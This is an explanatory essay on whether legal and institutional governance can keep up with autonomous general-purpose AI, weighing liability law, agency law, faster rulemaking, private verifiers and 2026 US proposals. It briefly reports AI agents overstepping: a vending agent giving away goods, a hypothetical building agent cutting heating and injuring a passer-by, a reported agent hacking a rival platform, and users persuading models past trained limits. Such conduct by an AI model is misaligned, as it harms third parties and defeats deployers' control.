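# Whether legal and institutional governance can keep pace with autonomous general-purpose AI

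## What governs an AI system, and what keeping pace would mean

AI governance is the body of laws, technical standards, checklists and review procedures that governments, firms and professional bodies use to try to control how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI). Much of it was developed for software with a single job, such as scoring loan applications. The most widely used AI systems now do many jobs, and a growing number act without a person approving each step. Can the existing instruments change quickly enough, and draw fine enough distinctions, to govern such systems? When a system buys, trades or runs equipment on its own, can people supervise it, or must limits be built into the system itself?

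A general-purpose AI model is trained broadly enough to do many different tasks, so firms can build it into many products. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) contrasts such models with task-specific AI, which does a particular task in a particular domain. An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps with limited human involvement, using tools and acting on other systems. The provider of a model or system is the firm that develops it, and the deployer is the firm that puts it to use.

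### An agent at work

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) opens with an example from 2025, when the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude had to choose the stock, set prices, manage the inventory and make a profit. It found suppliers for the speciality drinks employees wanted, but at one point it offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It also sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave employees steep discounts when they asked, and by the end of the month the machine had lost money.

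Anthropic later repeated the experiment with improved models and a second agent acting as chief executive. Results were much better in its own offices, but at the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

The sums were trivial, and newer models have since replaced the ones in both runs. The example is still useful because the loss built up over weeks of small decisions, most of which would have looked ordinary if checked individually.

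### The four instruments

Legislatures write statutes, agencies fill in the details with regulations, and judges develop the general law of contract and of liability for harm. Law binds everyone within its jurisdiction and is enforced through fines, damages or exclusion from a market. Changing it takes an amendment, a formal rulemaking procedure, or a court case that happens to raise the relevant issue.

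The most prominent law written for AI is the European Union's AI Act, first proposed in 2021 and taking effect in stages. As Gardhouse and colleagues describe it, the Act sorts AI systems into tiers of risk by their intended use. It bans some practices outright and requires assessments of high-risk systems similar to those in EU product-safety law. Lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models later in the negotiations. The Act also requires providers to report a "serious incident" to a regulator. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on the most powerful models, imposes a similar duty for a "critical safety incident".

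A technical standard is a detailed specification that firms can follow to show that they comply with a law. At standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, committees that include industry experts write the standards and revise them by consensus. Following a standard is voluntary, but under the AI Act, a firm that follows an officially recognised one is presumed to have met the matching legal duty, which gives firms a strong reason to follow it. For providers of general-purpose models, a voluntary code of practice serves a similar purpose.

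Anyone can write a checklist, but it is binding only where a manager, a contract or a statute requires someone to fill it in. A checklist for the vending machine might include questions about whether the developers had tested the agent on customers who haggle, and who could switch it off. Several AI companies have written longer documents of this kind. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, twelve companies published or updated a "Frontier AI Safety Framework" in 2025, setting out how they plan to manage risks as their models become more capable. A company can quickly rewrite its own checklist without anyone else's agreement, so the checklist gives outsiders little control over the company.

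In ethical review, a committee reads a proposal before the work begins and approves it, refuses it or sends it back. The usual model is the institutional review board, which reviews research on human subjects. A research board has power where the law or a funder requires its approval, while an ethics committee inside a company has only the power that management gives it. The principles of ethical review are broad enough that members can apply them to a new technology without redrafting them. But members judge a plan, which suits a study with a fixed protocol better than an agent that will choose its own steps for months.

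### Why governance might fall behind

The oldest argument used here comes from David Collingridge, a British historian of science. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and that by the time the need is apparent, change has become "expensive, difficult and time-consuming". He called this the dilemma of control. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, restates it as a conflict between knowledge and control. A young technology is still fluid, so its harmful effects become evident only after people have turned it into products, deployed it widely and fitted it into social and economic life, where much else has come to depend on it.

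Fast adoption should make the dilemma worse. The United Nations panel observes that electricity took decades to reach most households, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. User numbers are an imperfect measure of how hard a technology is to change, since people can drop a chatbot as easily as they took it up. A technology becomes hard to change when firms have reorganised their work around it, which takes longer than gaining users.

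The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than the law and institutions meant to govern it. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collected the case for it. In his chapter, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, Marchant (2011) claims that technology is accelerating while legal oversight is, if anything, slowing down. He describes legislation as often gridlocked, regulation as frequently "ossified" and court proceedings as notoriously slow. Some problems then fall under increasingly obsolete frameworks, and others have no meaningful oversight at all.

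Andrew Askland's introduction to the volume adds that regulations often describe a "snapshot" of a technology and become outdated as the technology changes. In one of the book's examples, from air pollution law, the US Congress tied its clean-air requirements to the ozone limit of the day and made no allowance for a new one. The problem was foreseeable, because the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update that limit periodically. Peter French's foreword makes a related point about ethics. Weighing the greatest good of the greatest number requires some idea of whom a technology will affect and how, which people often lack when the technology is new.

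Writers sometimes treat the pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma as the same idea. The Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), a blog post, presents the dilemma as in a sense a restatement of the pacing problem. The two overlap, but their remedies differ. A parliament that could pass any law overnight would have no pacing problem, but it would still not know which law to pass in a technology's early years.

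Recent reports on AI safety describe this difficulty as an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The United Nations panel emphasizes the danger of waiting, since by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late to use it.

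The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says that evidence is scarce because researchers cannot yet explain or predict much of what models do and because developers keep much of what they know private. Incident reporting is an attempt to get developers to share more. Even with good evidence, governance would face other obstacles, including competition that rewards companies for releasing early and institutions that are slow to adapt.

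### Too late, or too coarse

All these arguments concern time, but a rule can also fail because it is too coarse to distinguish safe uses of a model from dangerous ones.

The United Nations panel makes a related point about medicine. General-purpose AI can cut the time that health workers spend on paperwork, but members of the public also ask the same systems about their health, and a fluent but false answer may do serious harm. A rule that applies to the model covers both uses in the same way, while a rule that applies to the provider's declared purpose may miss the second, because the provider of a general assistant may not have declared any medical purpose.

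One way to tell whether a rule failed because it was late or because it was too coarse is to ask whether it would have worked if lawmakers had passed or updated it on the day they needed it. If not, faster lawmaking would only have produced the same coarse rule sooner. Making a rule more precise can also make it late, because each added distinction takes time to draft and can go out of date. Keeping pace therefore has to mean both that a rule is in force and current while people are using the systems it covers, and that it separates the uses worth stopping from the rest.

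How a rule fails depends a good deal on how lawmakers word it. A bright-line rule has a fixed test, such as a number. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement on exports, applies its strictest controls to rockets that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. An open-textured norm needs judgement. The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, and much of the law on accidents turns on whether somebody took "reasonable care". (Lawyers often call such norms "standards", which invites confusion with technical standards.)

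The best-known bright-line rule for AI is the compute threshold, a legal trigger set by the number of operations used to train a model. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26. A firm, or a regulator with access to the figures, can work out in advance whether a model will exceed the threshold. But the threshold stays fixed when the facts behind it change. If developers learn to get the same abilities from less computation, a model that the legislature would have wanted to cover falls below it. A firm that wants to avoid the duties can also aim to finish training just below the threshold.

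"Reasonable care" does not go out of date in that way, because a judge can apply the standard to a machine that nobody had imagined when the law took shape. But firms may find out what it required only after the harm, when somebody has sued and a court has worked through the technical evidence, which can take years. Two courts may also reach different answers. An open-textured norm like this can draw distinctions only as fine as the judge is competent to make.

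### What "built into the system" can mean

Rules apply to firms and people. There is a further question of what actually stops an agent in the middle of a task.

Human supervision means that a person approves what the system does, watches it, or can stop it. These take very different amounts of work. An office manager who approves every price the vending agent sets will regularly spend hours on tedious work. A manager who can only switch the agent off has nothing to do until something goes wrong, but must notice the problem before they can act on it.

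A trained limit is a disposition, acquired in training, to refuse or avoid certain acts. For instance, Anthropic could train Claude to refuse requests for discounts that lose money. This is what people usually mean by "alignment" built into a system. A trained limit stays with the model wherever it is used, and it can take account of circumstances, such as whether the stock is about to expire. But it is a tendency of the same model whose conduct is in doubt, so a customer who persuades the model to ignore the limit has removed it.

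A hard limit is a separate mechanism that blocks an act whatever the model decides. For example, the payment system could reject every order above $200. If the agent has no other way to pay, nobody can get around this cap by persuading the model. But the cap applies only to the amount, so it would block a sensible order for $250 while allowing a foolish one for $150. Stock exchanges apply the same idea on a larger scale with circuit breakers, which halt trading after a steep fall in prices.

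Trained dispositions and mechanisms such as spending caps can both count as "built into the system", so people who agree on that phrase may want different things. One may want the provider to improve the model's training, while another may want a bank, an exchange or a grid operator to install a mechanism that works even if the training has failed. The checks also differ, because an inspector can test a spending cap by trying to exceed it, whereas testing a disposition means sampling the model's behaviour across many situations and hoping that they resemble future ones.

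A hard limit needs a fixed test that a machine can apply, so it tends to share the strengths and the crudeness of a bright-line rule. A trained limit can follow an open-textured norm such as "deal honestly", or even the law itself. Proposals for legal alignment, for example, call for AI systems designed to follow legal rules, principles and methods of interpretation.

### Five views

People who have thought about these problems disagree about the remedy, and some hold more than one of the following views.

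- Existing law is enough: the general law of harm, fraud and contract already covers AI, and courts can extend it case by case, as Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues.
- Governments can speed governance up, by using rules and institutions that they can revise as the technology changes.
- Developers should slow AI down, or governments should make them, because no realistic reform of governance would catch up.
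- People must supervise systems that act, with the authority and the practical means to intervene.
- Limits must be part of the system, whether as trained dispositions or as separate mechanisms, because people cannot follow everything that an agent does.

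## The view that existing law is enough

People who hold this view usually begin by pointing out that many older legal rules mention no particular technology. Under negligence law, someone who carelessly injures a stranger may have to pay damages, whether the cause was a cart, a boiler or a computer program. Contract, fraud and agency (the law on acting for someone else) work in much the same way. So does most data protection law, which applies to whoever decides why and how to use people's personal information. Because these rules don't depend on the technology involved, supporters of this view argue, much of the pacing problem disappears.

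### Old rules and new machines

Dickinson uses the passenger elevator as a historical test case. When elevators spread through American cities in the late nineteenth century, courts asked whether the owner had used due diligence to make them reasonably safe, as they would have for anything else. Legislatures soon added detailed rules on ropes, brakes and operators. Minnesota required licensed operators, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people, and New York barred women from operating elevators before seven in the morning. Courts still use the general test of care, while those statutes now look quaint. But some of the statutes also required safety clutches and automatic doors, and a few silly clauses do not show that passengers would have been as safe without the statutes.

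Dickinson's example from defamation is closer to AI. ChatGPT falsely stated that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. No person wrote that sentence, but Dickinson, following the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, points out that defamation law has never required the defendant to have written the words. An American telephone company faced libel liability after printing a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear" in its directory. The claimant has to show that the defendant published a false and damaging statement and was at fault, which today usually means being at least careless. An AI developer could be at fault for a defective design, or for continuing to publish a falsehood after being told of it.

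Courts have also had little trouble rejecting the argument that a machine, rather than the company using it, is responsible for what it does. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2025) describes a case in which an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could have a discount. The airline refused to pay, and suggested to a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable.

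Contracts that an agent makes may need a little more thought. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points to a United Nations model law that makes the user of an automated system responsible for its transactions, unless the other party knew, or ought to have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way. Under such a rule, the owner of the vending machine would probably have to honour a generous discount, but might be able to recover the PlayStation that the agent gave away.

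Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, reached a similar position by a different argument. In a 2013 article she criticised the habit of treating "technology" as the thing to regulate. Lawmakers normally care about a harm, and the same harm can often arise without the technology, so a statute aimed at the technology tends to cover both too much and too little. She accepted that old law sometimes falls short, because new technology can make it unclear how a rule applies or leave the rule covering the wrong conduct, and she wanted lawmakers to look for those mismatches.

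### The case against special statutes

Dickinson goes further and argues that laws written for one technology often do harm. His first reason comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. To write good rules for self-driving cars, legislators would need to know what the sensors can do, what the local roads are like, and how much risk people in each place will accept. Much of this knowledge is scattered among millions of people, and some of it does not exist until they have to make a choice. A statute written without it legally requires people to act on a guess. Courts at least decide one dispute at a time and can examine its facts, although a judge's ruling also affects people who were not part of the case.

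Dickinson also expects large technology companies to shape any technology law, because regulators depend on them for expertise. California's legislators rushed through a privacy statute in 2018 to head off a stricter ballot initiative, and relied partly on language from lobbyists. Large firms could absorb the costs of compliance more easily than small ones. Dickinson accepts that the statute still expanded users' rights, so the example is better evidence of industry influence than that Californians would have been better off without the statute. Large companies can also outspend an injured person in court.

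His last argument is that special statutes become rigid. The US Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986 to deal with hackers, and ten years later extended it to practically every computer connected to the internet. The Act made it an offence to "exceed authorized access", and by the 2000s an employee who checked personal email at work against company policy was arguably breaking the law. The Supreme Court adopted a narrower reading in 2021, in the case of a police officer who had searched a licence-plate database for private reasons.

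This example seems to count both for and against the view. Much of the trouble came from broad wording, but broad wording also lets general law adapt. Lower courts disagreed about those three words for decades before the Supreme Court settled the matter, so it is hard to be confident that judges will soon decide who is responsible for AI agents.

### Whether there is time

Courts develop the law slowly, so the view is more plausible if AI spreads slowly too. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that it will. They distinguish four stages, which are inventing new methods, making products, people first using those products, and reorganising work around them. Invention can be very fast while training, purchasing and worries about safety still slow change in hospitals and banks. Factories took decades to get the full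 benefit of electric motors, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work.

In a September 2025 guide to the essay, they added that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, which gives institutions many chances to intervene. They thought this would hold even if AI systems began to improve themselves.

The adoption figures that Desai and Riedl collect are mixed. A report from April 2026 found that only 2% of American households were paying for a generative AI subscription, compared with 25% for streaming. Subscriptions understate use, though, because many people use free versions, and a McKinsey estimate from late 2025 put the share of consumers using generative AI to shop at close to 55%. The change has gone much deeper in software. As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its own codebase. An AI company is hardly a typical employer,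 but the figure shows that reorganisation can be quick where the people using AI also build it.

The average pace of adoption may also be the wrong measure, because an agent can injure a stranger on the first day that one customer uses it. Slow adoption does give institutions time to respond to harms that grow as a technology spreads, such as job losses.

### A regulator that applies the law it has

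Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has taken up a version of this view. On 8 October 2026 it announced that ten large AI developers had changed how they handle personal data, or had promised to. It then turned to AI agents. Richard Nevinson, its director of technology regulation, said that autonomy is "not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a November report on online advertising, follows the same approach. One chapter applies existing duties, such as accountability, transparency and proportionate use of personal information, to advertising that uses language models and agents.

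The regulator has also accepted that existing law does not fit every case. Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, reports that the regulator regards some problems as still open, including how people can get their details removed from a model already trained on them. This is difficult because a trained model, unlike a database, does not hold those details in a separate record that a firm can delete.

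Another difficulty is deciding who owes the duties. Data protection law puts most of them on the "controller", which decides the purpose of the processing, and fewer on a "processor", which follows the controller's instructions. SCL's *When AI Acts*, an article for technology lawyers, notes that one firm may supply an agent's model, another its tools and a third its data, which makes the roles much harder to assign. The ICO asked for evidence on this question by 20 November, and the answers will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*).

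The ICO and Dickinson both think that autonomy leaves existing duties in place, but they would agree on little else. The ICO enforces a statute and is adding detailed guidance to it. Dickinson would rely mostly on judges, and he cites research suggesting that the EU's data protection law deprived consumers of useful apps. The ICO's approach has one clear practical advantage, since a regulator can question a firm before anyone has been hurt.

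### Agency law as a specification for software

Agency law has long dealt with people who act for others and sometimes exceed their instructions. It governs the relationship between the agent, the "principal" who appoints the agent, and the third parties they deal with. Some scholars want to extend it to AI agents. Desai and Riedl think this would be a mistake, because software does not respond to pay, dismissal or lawsuits, and because treating it as a person could let the firms behind it escape liability. They use agency law to identify harms to avoid, and ask what engineers can do about each.

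Much of their answer relies on the application programming interface (API), through which one program requests a service from another. An agent that orders pizza must send a request to the restaurant's server, and the restaurant can program the server to reject an order for a thousand pizzas. Online shops already deal with strangers and bots in roughly this way, and Americans spend more than $1 trillion a year at them.

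Desai and Riedl look to value alignment to address what interfaces cannot prevent. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes value alignment as the notion that an AI system must act in accordance with its users' values. They find that the computer science lacks two elements of agency law. The first is the agent's duty to be loyal to the principal and avoid conflicts of interest. A travel agent, for example, should not secretly favour the hotel that pays the best commission. The second is protection for third parties, whom the theory of software agents largely ignores. Desai and Riedl want developers to add the duties of loyalty to alignment training.

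This proposal is sensible for ordinary commerce, where the agent makes requests through the shop's interface. It offers less protection against an agent that finds another way in. Reed and colleagues cite a July 2026 report in *The Times* that a rogue OpenAI agent had hacked a rival platform by itself. Deployers also still need a reason to pay for careful design, which liability can provide.

### A negligence claim, step by step

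Suppose a landlord tells an AI agent to reduce an office building's heating bill, which is a lawful task. The agent discovers that an old controller on the building's network also runs the heating that keeps the pavement outside free of ice. Nobody knew that the agent could reach this controller. The agent switches off the pavement heating, and a passer-by slips and breaks her hip.

A woman injured in a building run by an AI agent can sue the landlord who deployed the agent, the software firm that adapted a general-purpose model to run buildings, or the model's provider. The agent itself cannot be sued because it is not a legal person, and it owns nothing. Whichever defendant she chooses, she must prove that it owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused her injury, and that the injury was of a foreseeable kind.

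Courts do not usually require a defendant to have foreseen the exact sequence of events, so the landlord could be liable even if nobody foresaw what the agent would do. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a British case of 1963, workmen left paraffin lamps around an open manhole, and a lamp that fell in exploded and burned a boy. The boy won because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. The passer-by can likewise argue that an agent with access to a building's controls might well make some part of the building dangerous. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* would help her, since it warns that agents may misinterpret instructions or act unexpectedly, and that third parties may suffer loss. She would still have to identify a precaution that a reasonable landlord would have taken, such as limiting the agent to the boilers.

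Reed and colleagues direct their main objection at this step. Liability rests on the assumptions that the defendant knew of the risk and could control it, and agents weaken both. The agent chose how to pursue the landlord's goal. The model's provider knows about its weaknesses but knows nothing about this building. The landlord, who does know the building, may be unaware of the weaknesses because firms further up the supply chain keep such information confidential or have not noticed the problem themselves. Some risks appear only when one firm's software interacts with another's.

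They argue that treating the AI agent as a kind of employee or a faulty tool does not solve this, because responsibility for machines and legal agents also depends on what was foreseeable. That is too strong for employees, since an employer generally has to pay for an employee's negligence at work even if the employer took every care. But someone must first show that the employee was negligent, and courts have no settled test for whether a program was negligent.

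Dickinson reports one proposal for such a test, from the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis. He would call an AI system reasonable if it causes less harm at a task than the weighted average for everyone who does that task, human or machine. The court would not have to examine the model's inner workings, but it would need accident figures that may not exist for a new kind of agent.

Reed and colleagues would still hold the deploying firm mainly responsible and give the other parties a share of liability that reflects their knowledge, control and contribution to the risk. They worry that a liability system based on human foresight may become increasingly unworkable.

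Dickinson concedes that fault may be hard to find inside an AI system, but offers several replies. Under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a court presumes carelessness when an accident is of a kind that ordinarily happens only through negligence, and the defendant must then show that it took care. A federal court let claims over sudden acceleration in Toyota cars go ahead even though the claimants' expert could not identify a precise software bug. The doctrine may help the passer-by less, since three firms were involved with the agent and nobody has much experience of what ordinarily goes wrong with such agents.

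Strict liability would relieve a claimant of proving fault. American courts developed it for defective products in the mid-twentieth century, but Dickinson notes that for design defects it has drifted back towards negligence, because the claimant must usually show that a reasonable alternative design existed. A fully strict rule for AI systems is possible, and several scholars support one, but someone would have to adopt it. EU legislators did something similar with a 2024 directive that extends product liability to software. Relying on new rules like these reduces the view that existing law is enough to the more modest claim that existing law contains good models for new law.

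When no one can be proved at fault for a loss, Dickinson prefers to rely on private insurance, which would pay the passer-by's hospital bill. But if the passer-by's own health insurance paid, the landlord would have no reason to be more careful next time. Liability insurance for the landlord might give him one if the insurer charged more for an agent with unrestricted access to the building.

### Which agent did it

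The example so far assumes that everyone knows whose agent switched off the heating. Suppose instead that two tenants and a maintenance contractor also run agents on the building's network. *How to Count AIs*, an article on liability for AI agents, deals with this kind of case. Software has no body, and its users can copy it, split it up or delete it, so an injured person may be unable to single out the AI responsible. The passer-by's claim would then fail on causation, however careless somebody was. (If all the agents belonged to the landlord the difficulty would mostly vanish, because she needs to identify a defendant and not a particular copy of a program.)

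Better records are the obvious remedy. *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the ICO has questioned firms that build and use agents on 30 points, including six-part agent identifiers and tamper-evident logs. But a court cannot make a firm produce logs it never kept, so a regulator, an insurer or a contract has to require them in advance. The general law of negligence therefore depends on outside rules for the records it needs.

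### After the harm

Courts also act only once somebody has been hurt. Supporters of the general-law view can answer that the prospect of paying damages changes behaviour before then. It probably would for the landlord, who has assets, can expect a claim, and can restrict the agent at little expense. It is a weaker deterrent for a firm that could cause far more harm than it could ever pay for. Compulsory insurance would narrow that gap, but it too would need a statute in most places.

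Even ordinary claims may take a long time to produce usable law. Dickinson cites *Huang v. Tesla*, which followed the 2018 death of a driver whose car steered into a highway barrier while on Autopilot. The family blamed the car's design, and Tesla blamed the driver's inattention. Tesla settled in 2024, just before the trial, so no court decided who was right.

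## The view that governance can be sped up, and the view that AI should be slowed down

Slow courts are part of a wider mismatch between fast AI and slow institutions. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei compared this mismatch to a scene in *The Lord of the Rings* in which two hobbits try to rouse Treebeard, a wise but slow tree, before an army cuts down his forest. Some people want to speed up governance, and others want to slow down AI.

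### Rules that can change without a new statute

Because every change to a statute needs a new majority, most proposals for faster governance put less in the statute and let others fill in the rest.

When a statute is paired with a code of practice, the statute states a general duty, and officials can revise the details in the code without going back to parliament. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and an EU code sets out how. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. They have committed, for example, to reassess risks after a serious incident and to add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. But a provider can decline to sign and show compliance another way, so the drafters have a reason to keep the code close to what the large firms will accept.

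A legislature can also let an agency change a definition. The AI Act allows the European Commission to move the Act's compute threshold as training becomes more efficient. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would give a narrower power. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, the bill would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a new official in the Commerce Department could *increase* that number by rule. This seems the wrong way round, because the official could release developers from the law as large training runs became ordinary, but could not extend it to a dangerous model trained with less computation.

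A regulatory sandbox lets a firm test a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, with some penalties suspended. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened a well-known one for financial firms in 2016, and the AI Act requires each member state to set up at least one for AI. A firm that follows the agreed plan in good faith is exempt from the Act's fines but must still compensate anyone it injures. Sandboxes help with Collingridge's problem of ignorance as well as delay, because officials can watch a system at work before they write rules for it. They suit a product with one known use, such as a tool that scores loan applications. Testing a general-purpose agent on one bank's customers for a few months would reveal much less, because other firms will put it to other uses.

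Expiry dates make it easier to act on thin evidence, because a mistaken order will not last. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding. But an order also lapses when officials are too busy or too divided to renew it, even if the danger remains.

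Karen Kornbluh, a former US ambassador, proposes in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (2026) that Congress set deadlines for regulators too, with default rules that take effect if an agency misses them. Congress did this for hazardous waste in 1984, when it banned firms from putting untreated waste in the ground after set dates unless the Environmental Protection Agency had written treatment standards by then. This gave companies that would normally have gained from delay a reason to want the agency to finish on time.

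A default can also favour the developer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed federal framework in which CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, would have to evaluate each model before its release. If CAISI missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so the check depends on the centre having enough staff. Kornbluh puts the centre's budget at about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion that the Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs. Blocking release until the evaluation was finished would protect the public better when the centre was overworked, but it would also delay harmless models.

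### Private auditors with a public licence

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a larger change in a 2023 paper on "regulatory markets". The government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum rate of some harm, and license private firms to work out how to achieve them. Every AI developer would have to hire one of these regulators and follow its rules. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods of oversight, and the government would check their results and withdraw the licence of any that fell short. These firms could pay engineers what the AI industry pays and revise their methods without waiting for a legislature.

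California has adopted part of the idea. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for "independent verification organizations" that assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. The FRONTIER Act would license similar organisations nationally. It would cover developers that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Their verifiers could see unredacted records at any time and would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, prefers this approach to writing detailed technical standards into law, because practices and capabilities will change.

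The bill leaves the verifier to decide whether a developer has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is very hard to judge and people disagree about it, but the bill would give the decision to a company that the developer hires. A lenient verifier will presumably find clients more easily than a strict one. Hadfield and Clark would rely on the government to notice bad results, which is reasonable for harms that happen often enough to count, such as car crashes, but much less reassuring for a catastrophe that may happen only once.

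A further, practical objection, raised in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), is that no independent market for verification exists yet. ARI would have the government do the checking first, hand it over gradually if good private firms appear, and always keep the power to act. The Institute for Security and Technology says that with only about five frontier developers, government assessment might be faster and more independent. With so few possible clients, losing even one would also be hard on a verifier. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by requiring an annual report to Congress on whether the verifiers remain independent of the AI industry.

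### Regulators that use AI

If AI speeds up the work of developers, it might do the same for officials. Nick Caputo, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, argued in a 2026 essay that agencies could use AI to gather information, reason and remember better, and make their decisions easier for outsiders to inspect. The economist James Broughel objected in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026) that Caputo describes what agencies could produce with AI but leaves out what officials and firms want.

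His main example is how US agencies make rules. An agency publishes a proposal, invites comments, and must address the significant ones or a court may strike down the rule. When the Government Accountability Office surveyed 52 program offices, almost all reported that comments had led to at least some substantive changes. Broughel thinks the process worked partly because a detailed comment took a lot of work to write, which showed that the sender had something at stake and probably knew something useful.

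The New York attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million public comments on the 2017 repeal of net neutrality were fabricated, and generative AI now makes such comments nearly free to produce. Officials who cannot tell informed comments from fake ones may start to discount them all, which would give people with real knowledge less reason to write. An agency can also use AI to produce a thorough-looking justification for a decision it has already made for other reasons. Broughel therefore expects government to become busier and justify its decisions better without making better ones, unless reforms make agencies answer for outcomes.

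In his reply to Broughel, Caputo agrees that agencies need the right incentives and that legal reform is probably necessary, but he thinks AI could help create those incentives, because Congress, the courts and the public could use it to examine agency decisions directly. A judge's staff might check an agency's stated reasons against a hundred thousand pages of evidence in an afternoon, though they still could not find a reason that nobody wrote down. Broughel's evidence comes mostly from before agencies had capable AI, and Caputo's reply is a prediction, so the exchange doesn't settle much about how agencies with capable AI would behave. Faster drafting would also not shorten comment periods or lawsuits.

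*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) would go further and have software apply the law each time an agent acts. Every agent would have a registered owner, and the software would check each act against the legislation in force at that moment. An amendment could then reach all registered agents at once. Somebody would still have to pass the amendment, and one limit the paper lists is that some participants will stay outside the scheme.

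### The American proposals of autumn 2026

Three sets of proposals came out in the United States that autumn, and none had become law by early December. The most developed set is in a California report that Newsom commissioned in September through Executive Order N-9-26 (2026). His office released the report on 18 November. Hadfield was one of four outside experts who advised on it.

According to the Governor's office in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that the state, instead of the companies, set baseline safety standards. Independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would need a verified way to shut their models down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs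 its own successor without human input. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office. Without waiting for him, lawmakers introduced bills on recursive self-improvement and independent oversight on the first day of the new legislative session in December, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

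Senator Mark Kelly's plan, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), borrows from nuclear and biological safety. Technical, health and national security agencies would define AI hazard levels, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and set safeguards for each. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies with full access to their models and facilities. Companies that knowingly concealed serious risks could face civil liability.

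Kelly's hazard levels address coarseness as well as delay, because a less dangerous model would face lighter rules. But a model's danger is harder to measure than nuclear material, which an inspector can weigh, because the danger depends partly on who is using the model and which tools it can reach. The agencies would have six months to publish the levels. The framework has no provision for a missed deadline, so Kornbluh's default rules would be useful there.

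The third proposal is the SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs' office, describes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models. Kornbluh adds that government-assigned testers would check models before release or broad internal use, and that developers would be liable for reasonably foreseeable injuries. The sponsors published only an outline on 19 November, and Beyer said they were still seeking advice on the text.

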